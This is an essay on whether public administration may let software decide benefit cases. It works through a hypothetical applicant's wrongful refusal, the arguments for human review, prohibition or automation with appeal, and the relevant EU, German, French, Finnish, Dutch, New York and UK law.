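*Individual justice* means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. A statistical score for Marta is based on what happened to people who resembled her in certain recorded ways, so even if it is accurate, nobody has yet considered Marta herself. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) raises a related objection to predictive algorithms in court. Their authority comes from patterns in a population, whereas the law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation to understand the individual.

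One objection is that officers generalise too. An experienced officer interprets a payslip by drawing on the many others they have seen. Huq adds that the state relies on evidence about whole populations when it requires seatbelts or vaccinations, and he sees no reason why similar evidence should be inadequate for a prediction about one person.

He thinks the case for individual evidence is stronger when the state has to establish what somebody did. His example is a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen something else if the screen had been another colour. A risk score based on Marta's age and district is like the owner's bet. It would be the same whether or not she had a second job, so it might justify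 opening her file but could not show that she had hidden any income.

This distinction is useful for fraud cases, but it supports requiring evidence about Marta more than it supports requiring a human to weigh that evidence. Payroll records are individual evidence, and a computer can read them. To justify requiring an officer, Binns needs the further premise that only people weigh a case on its merits. He also recognises that uneven application of human judgement challenges his view. If officers study some files and pass others without scrutiny, the clients whose files go unstudied get a worse kind of justice.

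Whatever the result, a client may want to put her case to someone and learn the reasons for the decision. *Thought styles on administrative justice systems* (Arvind et al., 2024) describes a model of administration in which an agency gives claimants a full and fair opportunity to make their case before it determines what they deserve. American lawyers would call this procedural due process, which at its core requires notice and some kind of hearing. Huq concedes that it is hard to make sense of a hearing without a person who listens or reads.

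He nevertheless doubts that the interest in being heard requires a human decision. Courts and agencies already issue many decisions without reasons, and an ordinary defendant may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. A machine's decision does have reasons, which its designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. A second program may explain a complex model better than an official can.

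Huq tests his view on a real case that closely resembles Marta's. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her in error, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq rejects the seemingly natural conclusion that everyone in her position should get a human review, because such a right cannot be reserved for people who were wrongly refused. People whom the system rightly refused will use it too, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell them apart. Money and education probably predict who asks for a review better than having a good case does. In his view, an error in Taylor's own case does not by itself establish a wrong, and her real complaint, if she has one, is that the system was flawed.

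He would therefore replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that uses sound data, meets the usual standards of performance, and respects due process, privacy and equality. This makes sense for someone who designs a benefit system and has to minimise errors across all of it, but it offers much less to the person who suffers one. Matching software could pass every audit and still merge Marta's record with her neighbour's, and she is the one who knows she has never worked for the second employer. Most urgently, she needs a letter that asks about that employer before the department refuses her, and somebody or something that can act on her answer. Hearing people in this way does not necessarily require an officer to decide every file.

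Corrêa and colleagues see human oversight as a way to have a person whom the law can hold responsible for the outcome. Software has no legal personality. It cannot compensate a victim, and the threat of a penalty does not deter it.

The law may hold the wrong person responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase to describe cases in which people blame someone who had only limited control over an automated system. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

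Boeing, for example, at first blamed the pilots after two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. As Crootof and colleagues recount, investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system and learned that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, so the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information. The officer who confirmed Marta's refusal is in a similar position to those pilots. Her name is on the decision, but she did not choose the matching software, write the summary or set the size of her queue.

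Elish's warning is a reason to place responsibility with people who control the system, such as the minister or agency head whom Australian legislation usually nominates. They can hold that responsibility without reading the client's file. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar view of British and European law. It argues that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the human's control, so legislators should assign responsibility according to what each arrangement can achieve and avoid scapegoating the person in the loop.

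**Dignity** is the hardest of these ideas to define. Huq cites a survey that found five meanings of the word in United States Supreme Court opinions. In the sense relevant here, a decision by a machine treats the client as an object to be processed, while a decision by a person shows respect.

Huq thinks the opposite may be true. In a busy benefits office, the client may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. Users of an automated therapist called Woebot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and Huq suggests that welfare claimants, who already face a lot of stigma, might welcome similar distance. He suspects that the demand for a human is little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share.

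This is a strong reply to the assumption that all clients would rather deal with a person, but some may still have good reason to. A woman who left her flat to escape a violent partner may dread telling an official about it, or typing it into a form that has no field for it. Dignity seems to support giving her the choice more than it supports either rule.

**Democratic legitimacy** concerns who exercises public power. When a parliament gives an official discretion, it expects that official to use it. If a software supplier decides, in writing the code, what counts as a reasonable effort to find housing, the power passes to someone neither parliament nor the minister chose for the task. Officers who decide cases also see where a rule has gone wrong, which keeps the law open to revision. Requiring an officer for each refusal also limits how fast the state can act, because a department cannot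 then issue 10,000 refusals overnight.

Huq accepts that human decisions can have such benefits, but he thinks other institutions could provide them. He also doubts that scattered individuals can correct an imbalance of power by each invoking a right. This second objection is much weaker against a law that requires officials to decide, because such a law binds the department whether or not any client invokes it.

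### Nine jobs for one officer

Governments that insist on human involvement rarely say what they want the human to do. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles, which the examples below apply to Marta's application.

| Job | What the officer contributes |
|---|---|
| Correction | Notices that the second wage belongs to another Marta Novak |
| Resilience | Halts the refusals or processes files by hand if the matching software breaks down |
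| Justification | Gives Marta reasons for the refusal |
| Dignity | Shows Marta that a person has considered her situation |
| Accountability | Takes the blame or the legal liability if the refusal is wrong |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that the department has kept human values in the process |
| Friction | Slows the rate at which the department can refuse people |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that automation would otherwise remove |
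| Interface | Helps Marta to use the system |

One officer can do several of these at once, but doing one well may mean failing at another. An officer who spends an hour on each file adds plenty of friction but causes long delays. Justification is especially easy to fake. Ideally, the officer understands how the software reached its recommendation and can explain it, as French administrative law requires. Otherwise she makes up a plausible reason afterwards, and Marta receives a fluent explanation that doesn't give the real reason for the decision.

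The job chosen for the officer also determines what a department should measure. If the job is correction, the department can count errors with and without the officer, but that count doesn't measure dignity. If an audit shows that officers catch no errors, a department that still defends them as error-catchers should say what other job they are doing.

Policymakers tend to allocate work by listing what people do well and what machines do well, then adding a person to supply whatever the machine lacks. Crootof and colleagues consider this a trap, because the combination can be worse than either part. Officers slow the system down, their prejudices make its decisions less consistent, and its speed leaves them no time to use their knowledge of context. Crootof and colleagues recommend that the law regulate the whole human-in-the-loop system, including the officer's screen, training and workload.

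### What makes involvement meaningful

Whether Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers a decision depends on the quality of the human's contribution. According to official guidance that Huq cites, the article does not apply if a person reviews the system's output and takes account of other factors in making the final decision. The regulation does not explain how to assess whether a review is good enough. Corrêa and colleagues list three common reasons why it might not be: the overseer relies too much on the system, has too little time, or knows too little to challenge it.

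Time is the easiest to calculate. An officer who handles 200 files in a seven-hour day without a break has 2.1 minutes for each. Marta's file has forty pages, which leaves about three seconds a page, so the officer will read the one-page summary instead.

She could vary her pace. If she spends one minute on each of 180 routine files, she has 240 minutes left for the other 20, or 12 minutes each. This works only if she can recognise the difficult files within a minute, but Marta's refusal looks ordinary. If the department gave every file 15 minutes, she would get through 28 a day, and the department would need just over seven officers to handle the same 200 files.

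Even with enough time, the officer needs **access to the file**. Marta's payslips show that she has one employer, and she points this out in her covering letter, but the summary includes neither document. The documents would not help an officer who does not know that fuzzy matching confuses people with the same name. *Competence* here includes knowing the software's typical mistakes as well as the housing rules.

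Such competence may be scarce. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German agencies. The officials said that digital skills were limited outside specialist units and workloads were very heavy, so staff saw overseeing imperfect tools as a further burden. The officials were recruited through a course on AI and are too few to represent German administration, but their complaint is plausible.

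The officer must also have *authority to depart* from the recommendation, in practice as well as on paper. If her manager requires her to justify every override in writing but not confirmations, she will learn to confirm the recommendations. A shortage of places can have the same effect, as in the model of the caseworker who saves her overrides.

Finally, the officer has to form her own judgement. If "refuse" is on the screen before she opens the file, she is only checking the software's answer. The department could hide the recommendation until she has reached a view, at least in a random sample of cases, but it would then lose much of the time it bought the software to save. This conflict is hard to avoid, because an officer who really decides takes nearly as long as she did before. If she spends only 2.1 minutes on a file, she probably isn't deciding. *How AI Can Learn From the Law* proposes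 to resolve the conflict by bringing in human experts only on appeal, which would give them more time per case but leave out clients who do not appeal.

### What the public wants

People tend to trust human decisions more than automated ones. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the perceived legitimacy of a legal decision fell as AI played a larger part in it. The same study found that legitimacy depended far more on whether the data had been gathered for that particular decision or aggregated by a third party than on who or what decided. In a 2018 survey that Huq cites, most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to using virtual care, although the question was as much about remote care as about automation.

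These findings are little help in judging when a client would accept an automated answer because it came sooner. A study could test this by offering people pairs of procedures that differ in waiting time, error rate and who decides, and recording which they choose. Marta, whose rent is due on Friday, might prefer an automated approval tomorrow to an officer's approval in six weeks, but she might feel differently if the decision were a refusal.

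The most recent large study concerns courts. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants rated decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human judge. Overall, this gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. It closed fully among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

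The gap closed even when the human's scrutiny was minimal. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing", because nominal oversight may make a flawed process look legitimate. If clients of a benefits office react the same way, a department could win most of the public trust that a human decision brings by giving an officer 2.1 minutes per file. Public opinion would then give the department little reason to allow 15 minutes.

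## The case for prohibition

If a token human review is enough to win public trust, supporters of a ban have a reason not to leave safeguards to the department. It may be safer for a legislature to ban certain uses of software in advance.

The case for prohibition draws much of its argument from two works but goes further than either, since neither calls for a general ban on automation. In *Extreme poverty and human rights*, Alston (2019), the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, reported to the General Assembly on welfare systems that run on digital data. He wants governments to regulate and change course. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to systems that decide about people by predicting what they will do. They want developers to prove that such a system is acceptable before anyone uses it.

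### Errors that reach people who cannot fight them

Welfare recipients tend to be poor and have little political power. Alston argues that governments therefore impose conditions and intrusions on them that better-off people would never accept. This lack of power also makes mistakes hard to correct. He cites figures showing that 11.9 million people in Britain, 22% of the population, lacked the essential digital skills for daily life in 2019. Clients who can't apply through the department's website will also be unable to use it to object to a decision.

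Some of his examples involve faults that affected many files. Sweden had to reverse a digital system in its employment service in 2018, after problems that had probably made as many as 15% of its decisions wrong. Ontario automated its eligibility decisions in 2014, and a year later the province's auditor general reported 1,132 cases of errors in eligibility and payments, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars. Caseworkers there reportedly had to use subterfuge to work around the software and get clients treated fairly.

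Unequal complaints also distort what a department learns about its errors. Suppose its software wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Of the 100 who have a lawyer in the family or plenty of time, 60 appeal. Of the other 900, only 90 do. The first group is a tenth of those wrongly refused but makes 40% of the appeals, so a department that fixes whatever clients complain about will fix that group's problems first.

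This argument has a gap, because people who can't contest a computer's mistake will often struggle to contest an officer's mistake too. A ban helps them only if software makes more errors than officers do, or errors that are harder to undo. Alston gives some reasons to expect that software's errors are harder to undo. Automated systems apply rules rigidly, so they often ignore circumstances such as missing an appointment to care for a relative. Their results may be worded in a way that leaves no room for questions, and how a risk score works is often secret. These reasons are plausible, but his report collects submissions and published cases and does not compare error rates between offices with and without automation.

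### Predictions about individuals

Wang and colleagues use *predictive optimization* to mean a system that uses machine learning to predict an individual's future and bases a decision on the prediction. A college uses predictive optimization if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades this way and admits those with the highest predictions. The term doesn't cover admitting everyone above a certain test score, or using software that imitates admissions officers' past choices.

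The definition excludes coded rules, including those that Indiana used to decide welfare eligibility. Much of the automation in benefit offices uses such rules, so the paper, which argues against risk scores, gives little support for banning it.

The developers of such a score must first choose something measurable to predict. Allegheny County wants to know which children are at risk of maltreatment, but its screening tool predicts placement in foster care or repeated referrals within two years. Referrals depend partly on whom the neighbours report. The tool was also trained on records of public services, which contain much less about families who pay for therapy privately.

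Agencies may apply a model to people who differ from those in its data. One American tool for pretrial detention decisions draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the tool's thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

Even with good data, individual lives are hard to predict. COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, had access to 137 facts about each person. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that a simple formula using two facts did almost as well. A correct prediction may still lead to a bad decision. If a student is likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, tutoring won't keep her in college. Some decisions help cause the predicted outcome, as when high bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.

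Unequal treatment of groups is hard to remove because a score can treat groups equally by some measures and unequally by others. Suppose 200 of 1,000 clients in district A have hidden some income, and 50 of 1,000 in district B. In both districts, a score flags 60% of the clients who hid income, and 60% of the clients it flags did hide income. Yet it wrongly flags 10% of the clients in district A who hid nothing (80 of 800), compared with about 2% in district B (20 of 950).

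| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who hid income | 200 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged | 120 | 30 |
| Honest clients | 800 | 950 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Share of honest clients flagged | 10% | 2.1% |

An honest client in district A is nearly five times as likely to be flagged as one in district B. The department could equalise these rates, but then flagged clients would no longer be equally likely to be cheating in both districts, or the score would find a larger share of the cheats in one district than in the other. Given such results, Wang and colleagues doubt that any technical repair can make a score fair. But the same arithmetic applies to officers. An inspector with the same hit rates would produce the same disparity, and nobody would have the figures to show it.

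Alston objects, more basically, that these systems determine a person's rights from the behaviour of a general population group. Binns and Geddes object on similar grounds. Wang and colleagues add a practical version of this objection, citing research on tools that predict whether defendants will turn up in court. The predictions for individuals were so uncertain that the tools put people with the same true risk into very different risk groups. If that happened with benefits, one client could be investigated and another paid, even though both had filled in their forms equally honestly.

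To test how widely their objections apply, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples of predictive optimization and chose eight to check for seven flaws. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight. But partial evidence can come from a similar system or from Wang and colleagues' own analysis, and the evidence for one life insurance tool is partial for all seven flaws. The researchers chose the eight for their impact and documentation, so the results don't show how common the flaws are among ordinary systems.

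They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate". A developer would have to answer 27 questions about the flaws before going ahead, whereas now civil society groups have to show the harm afterwards. They would demand more from systems that impose burdens, have severe effects or leave people no alternative provider, and a system for Marta's housing department fits at least the last two descriptions. The presumption would work as a ban wherever nobody can answer the questions, but a developer who can answer them could go ahead.

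### Safeguards that wear away

Canada's approach depends on departments maintaining their safeguards for as long as they use the software. Alston gives reason to doubt that they will. He writes that governments promise better service when they digitize welfare, but that digitization has often come with deep cuts to the welfare budget, fewer recipients and harsher sanctions. Most safeguards require staff to read files, answer questions or handle appeals. If a department automates because it can't afford enough officers, it will have trouble paying for these safeguards too.

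Suppose Marta's department replaces 40 officers with software and employs 15 people to check its output. The following year it has to cut ten more posts. If it cuts officers who process applications, the queue grows within weeks and the minister hears about it. If it cuts checkers, nobody sees a change until a fault gets through. The checkers can therefore be the first to go even if everyone acts in good faith.

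Wang and colleagues find a similar conflict between the right to contest a decision and the savings that justified the system. A client needs an explanation, access to the data and somebody who can correct it, and providing these uses up part of the savings. None of the eight systems they studied seemed to provide them adequately. They name the Dutch childcare benefits affair as a prominent failure of this kind.

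Budget cuts can still reduce the number of officers when the law requires one for each refusal, but the department then issues fewer refusals and its backlog grows. A manager can quietly shorten a review from 15 minutes to two, but removing the officer altogether takes a vote in parliament. Parliaments also face budget pressure, and Britain has already relaxed its limits on automated decisions.

A ban is also easier to check than a requirement to take care. An auditor can search the system's logs for refusals that no officer opened, and one such refusal is a breach. Deciding whether a department took enough care requires judgement, as with the consultation that might earn one more mitigation point in Canada. I think ease of checking is the strongest argument for prohibition, but it applies only while the forbidden practice is easy to recognise.

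### What existing laws forbid

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has "legal effects" for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.

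The last exception, authorisation by law, matters most for government because a benefits office seldom has a contract with its clients, and a client who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. Article 22 therefore mainly requires public bodies to get legislative approval before fully automating decisions. This resembles the Australian requirement of express authority, but adds protections for the client.

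Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows this and there is "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment" (in translation). Officials have a *margin of assessment* when courts defer to how they apply a vague legal term. Software alone could therefore apply a fixed income limit if a legal provision allowed it, but could not decide on the hardship waiver, which involves discretion.

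The section does not apply to procedures under Germany's Social Code, which governs most benefits. The code's equivalent provision, section 31a of its tenth book, allows full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It does not mention discretion, but it requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the client that the automatic procedure would miss, which would have covered Marta's letter about having only one employer.

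France allows fully automated administrative decisions under certain conditions. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, ruled that a self-learning algorithm may not be the sole basis of an individual decision if it can revise its own rules without the responsible body's control and validation. Officials must understand the system and how it changes well enough to explain to the client, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case.

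Under Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023, an authority may decide a matter automatically only if the matter doesn't call for case-by-case consideration and the decision follows processing rules that officials drew up beforehand. This would probably exclude a model that learned from old cases, because nobody wrote its rules. The French test might allow such a model if engineers prevented it from changing after training and officials could explain it.

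**Particular purposes.** The Dutch government used System Risk Indication, or SyRI, to combine personal data from many public databases and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Alston submitted a brief in the court case against it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because it did not strike a "fair balance" between that right and the fight against fraud. Nobody outside government could check how the model worked or why it had flagged someone. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, so the judgment bans only SyRI and schemes that are equally hard to verify. The court did not decide whether SyRI fell under Article 22.

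The AI Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to "detrimental or unfavourable treatment" that occurs in an unrelated social context or is "unjustified or disproportionate" to the behaviour. A housing department would probably breach the ban if it marked an applicant down for library fines, but not if it compared her wages with an income limit.

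New York's LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, barred state agencies from using automated decision systems in functions such as delivering public assistance unless the systems were subject to "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to change the result. The legislature amended the act in early 2025 with a bill mainly about disclosing hiring tools and keeping an inventory of the state's AI systems. The original wording therefore illustrates a ban on use without human review, but is a less reliable guide to what New York agencies must do now.

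### When a score is already the decision

Most of these rules depend on distinguishing a system that makes decisions from one that supports a person who makes them. The EU's Court of Justice had to make that distinction in December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA.

A bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only provided information and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every consumer loan when the score was too low.

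The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank, which had made the decision, could not explain the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

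The case was about a private contract, but the reasoning easily applies to a benefits office. If officers nearly always refuse applications that the software marks "refuse", the mark itself may be the decision under Article 22, even though an officer confirms it.

It remains unclear how much a recommendation must influence a decision to count as influencing it "strongly". Suppose officers follow 97 of every 100 recommended refusals. Like a low count of overrides, this figure can't show on its own whether they read the files. But if they refuse only 70 of every 100 such files when the department hides the recommendation, then the recommendation has a large effect on their decisions.

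This closes a loophole but weakens the argument that bans are easy to check. An auditor can no longer check compliance just by looking for an officer's name in the log and has to study how officers behave, so the ban again works partly as a standard of care.

The rules differ a good deal in what they would have done for Marta. The table assumes that each one applied to her department.

| Rule | Her refusal, with an officer's click | The same refusal with no officer |
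|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Possibly forbidden, if the officer drew strongly on the software | Forbidden unless legislation authorises it with safeguards |
| Germany, section 35a | Allowed | Forbidden, because of the hardship waiver |
| France, 2018 ruling | Allowed | Allowed if the software's rules are fixed and officials can explain them |
| Finland, 2023 law | Allowed | Forbidden, because her case needs individual consideration |
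| SyRI judgment | Her risk score is open to challenge if nobody can verify it | The same |
| AI Act, social scoring | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| New York, as signed | Forbidden unless the review was meaningful | Forbidden |

The German and Finnish tests are clear and strict, and one click avoids them.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The draft would state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes the current article as a general ban with listed exceptions and objects to the Commission's plan to move away from it.

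For public bodies the practical difference might be small, since authorisation by law would remain one of the grounds for automated decisions. But the court in the SCHUFA case relied on the article being a prohibition, and if it were worded as a permission, judges may be more willing to allow automated decisions in doubtful cases.

The member states seem to have resisted the new structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it appeared to have been dropped from the compromise text of 20 February 2026, which the states' negotiators were working from. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups that opposed the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists that position's main points, including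 the definition of personal data, research, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention automated decisions. The omission is consistent with leaving Article 22 unchanged, but a summary is not enough to confirm it.

The Council's position is not final either. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, after which the two have to negotiate a common text with the Commission. Until they finish, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply.

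### What a ban costs

A ban on automation keeps the existing process, in which officers can be slow and prejudiced. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. Delay alone can do a lot of harm. If 40,000 of the department's 60,000 yearly applications are simple approvals that software could grant overnight, and officers take six weeks over each, a ban adds about 240,000 weeks to clients' combined waiting time each year. Those clients are not at fault for the delay, and most will never know that the ban caused it.

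Supporters of a ban can point to alternatives to risk scores besides an officer's unaided judgment. Wang and colleagues note that, for a range of tasks, a well-designed formula that somebody could work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. A legislature can also set priorities by openly stated categories, as many countries did for Covid vaccines. When suitable applicants outnumber places, it can hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

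Marta is entitled to her supplement, so a lottery would be no use to her, but a plain formula for the income test might be. This reply works well in the case of predictive scores but poorly in the case of a ban on all full automation, which would also stop the formula from issuing decisions. Wang and colleagues themselves accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, causes other serious harm.

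Another objection is that a ban would change little except what the process is called. A department forbidden to let software refuse people would add a confirmation button and call the system decision support. Clients would get the same refusals slightly later, each with an officer's name on it. The law would then require what Crootof and colleagues call a "warm body".

The SCHUFA ruling and New York's original definition of meaningful review both address this problem, but they require somebody to examine what the officer does. A purpose-based ban avoids that difficulty. If the law forbids the department to use a fraud score built from age and district at all, it doesn't matter whether an officer or the software makes the decision. The drawback is that such a ban may also stop good uses of the same prediction. For example, a court could use a prediction that a defendant will probably miss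 their court date to detain them, or to send them a reminder and a bus ticket. To ban the detention but allow the help, a legislature would have to regulate what officials do with the prediction as well as the prediction itself.

The remaining objection concerns approvals. An award has legal effects just as a refusal does, so Article 22 as worded also covers automated approvals. Few people would feel wronged by an automated approval. German data protection law already has an exception that lets private insurers automate decisions granting a customer's request, and Canada's immigration department automates only positive decisions.

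### Queue, but never reject

A narrower ban could meet much of this objection. In *AllotNet*, a preprint on software for distributing humanitarian aid, Nowak (2026) states the rule that a system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. He argues that technology should change slowly where a mistake makes a person lose their aid. He has not trained the model on real data, so the preprint gives no evidence of how the rule works in an aid office.

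Under the rule, a benefits department could use software to sort files and, if the legislature allowed it, to approve the simple ones. Only an officer could refuse a client or cut or stop a payment. Clients in the 40,000 easy cases would no longer have to wait six weeks. The rule is also fairly easy to audit.

Sending doubtful files to an officer does not stop the officer from clicking through without reading them. It also creates a new way to refuse people, by leaving them in the queue. Suppose 200 doubtful files arrive each week and officers finish 150. After a year, 2,600 clients have received neither a payment nor a refusal, and if officers take the lowest risk scores first, the same high-scoring clients stay at the back. Unlike clients with a refusal letter, they may have no decision to appeal against.

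When a programme does not have enough money to help everyone, ranking households determines who gets help. A household ranked just below the point where the money runs out gets nothing, as it would if the software had rejected it. Nowak cites Togo's Novissi programme, which ranked households by mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29%. In the rural evaluation, it missed 53% of the households it was meant to reach.

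The rule therefore needs a time limit. If an officer hasn't decided within, say, 30 days, the department could pay the client provisionally until someone does. Marta could then pay her rent while the department found out about the other Marta Novak, but she would have to repay the money if she wasn't entitled to it. A visa or the last bed in a shelter is much harder to grant provisionally, so officers would have to handle the oldest of those cases first.

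## The case for automating decisions and correcting them on request

A department would need no time limit for doubtful files if its software decided every case immediately and officers dealt only with the clients who objected. Supporters of this arrangement argue that software should be compared with the officers departments actually employ, who disagree with one another, get tired and keep people waiting. They complain that their opponents instead compare it with an ideal officer who reads all forty pages.

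In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that American agencies could let machine-learning systems make some decisions without breaking existing constitutional or administrative law. On due process, they applied the Supreme Court's test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the client's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. Software that makes fewer mistakes than officers and costs less does well on this test. But the test, like Huq's standard of a well-calibrated machine decision, gives more weight to errors across all cases than to an error in any one client's case.

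### How much officials differ

The best-known measurements come from American asylum cases. For *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag collected about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges and 133,000 by 884 asylum officers. They compared officials in the same office who had decided claims by applicants from the same country, so that differences between the claims would tend to average out. In Miami's immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences in the strength of their cases are unlikely to explain a gap of 83 percentage points.

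Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand found a smaller but still large effect among American disability examiners in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013). Offices assign claims to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners approve a larger share than others. The researchers estimated that a different examiner could have changed the outcome for about 23% of applicants. They were studying how benefits affect employment, and their results don't show whether the strict or the lenient examiners were right.

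A single official can also be inconsistent. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue, 2016) found that asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had approved the previous one. The evidence that tiredness affects decisions is weaker. A study of Israeli parole boards found that favourable rulings fell from about 65% to almost none over a session and recovered after a meal break. Critics replied that the boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers at the end of a session, which could produce much of the same pattern.

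### What consistency is worth

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, calls this unwanted variation *noise*. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), he argues that software eliminates noise because a fixed program gives the same answer to the same facts, and that eliminating it prevents some errors and some unequal treatment. He accepts that software can reproduce discrimination present in its data or its target.

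*Noise* (2021), which Sunstein wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, combines the two kinds of error in a formula: the average squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. If officers calculate a monthly benefit correctly on average, but with a spread of $40, their average squared error is 1,600. Software that always pays $30 too little has a bias of $30 and no noise, so its average squared error is only 900.

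The software scores better on this measure, even though it underpays every client and the officers overpay about as many people as they underpay. The formula is appropriate for an insurer setting prices, but a client entitled to a fixed sum might reasonably care more about the chance of being underpaid. However, the department can correct the software's error by adding $30 to every payment, while no single adjustment would correct the officers' errors.

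The asylum figures are weaker support for automation than they look. Officials differ most when they have to judge whether a story is believable or how much a condition limits someone's work, and there is no agreed record of correct answers from which software could learn to make those judgements. Software could easily apply the income limit in Marta's case, but two officers with the same payslips would nearly always agree on it anyway. Noise is therefore a good argument for automating a decision only if the software can make the judgements on which officials differ.

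Delay is a better argument for automating simple decisions. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development automatically grants a Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs, to more than 900,000 people. Its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* estimates that granting the payment by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. That is roughly 12 minutes per grant, for a payment that follows almost mechanically from other benefits. In Britain, automated benefit processes handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours, according to figures quoted in Counsel, a magazine for barristers. The saving is less than five minutes a claim, so the processes probably did only a small part of the work on most claims.

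### Britain's permission with safeguards

Britain changed its data protection law along these lines on 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. The new rules don't apply to earlier decisions. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* counts the change among the most significant departures from EU data protection law since Brexit. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards.

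Four articles replace the old one.

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22A | Defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and a significant decision as one with legal or similarly significant effects |
| 22B | Restricts solely automated significant decisions that use special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity or trade union membership |
| 22C | Requires safeguards for all solely automated significant decisions |
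| 22D | Lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect, and add detail on safeguards |

Under Article 22C, an organisation must give people information about automated decisions that affect them and enable them to put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The organisation doesn't have to involve anyone before a decision takes effect.

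As Lewis Silkin (2026) points out, the permission does not cover special category data. To use it, a department needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority. An automated refusal of a disability benefit would nearly always fall under these stricter rules, because it uses health data. A decision based on Marta's income would not, but her payslip may list union dues. If the software reads the whole payslip and uses only the total, lawyers could argue about whether the decision rests partly on her union membership.

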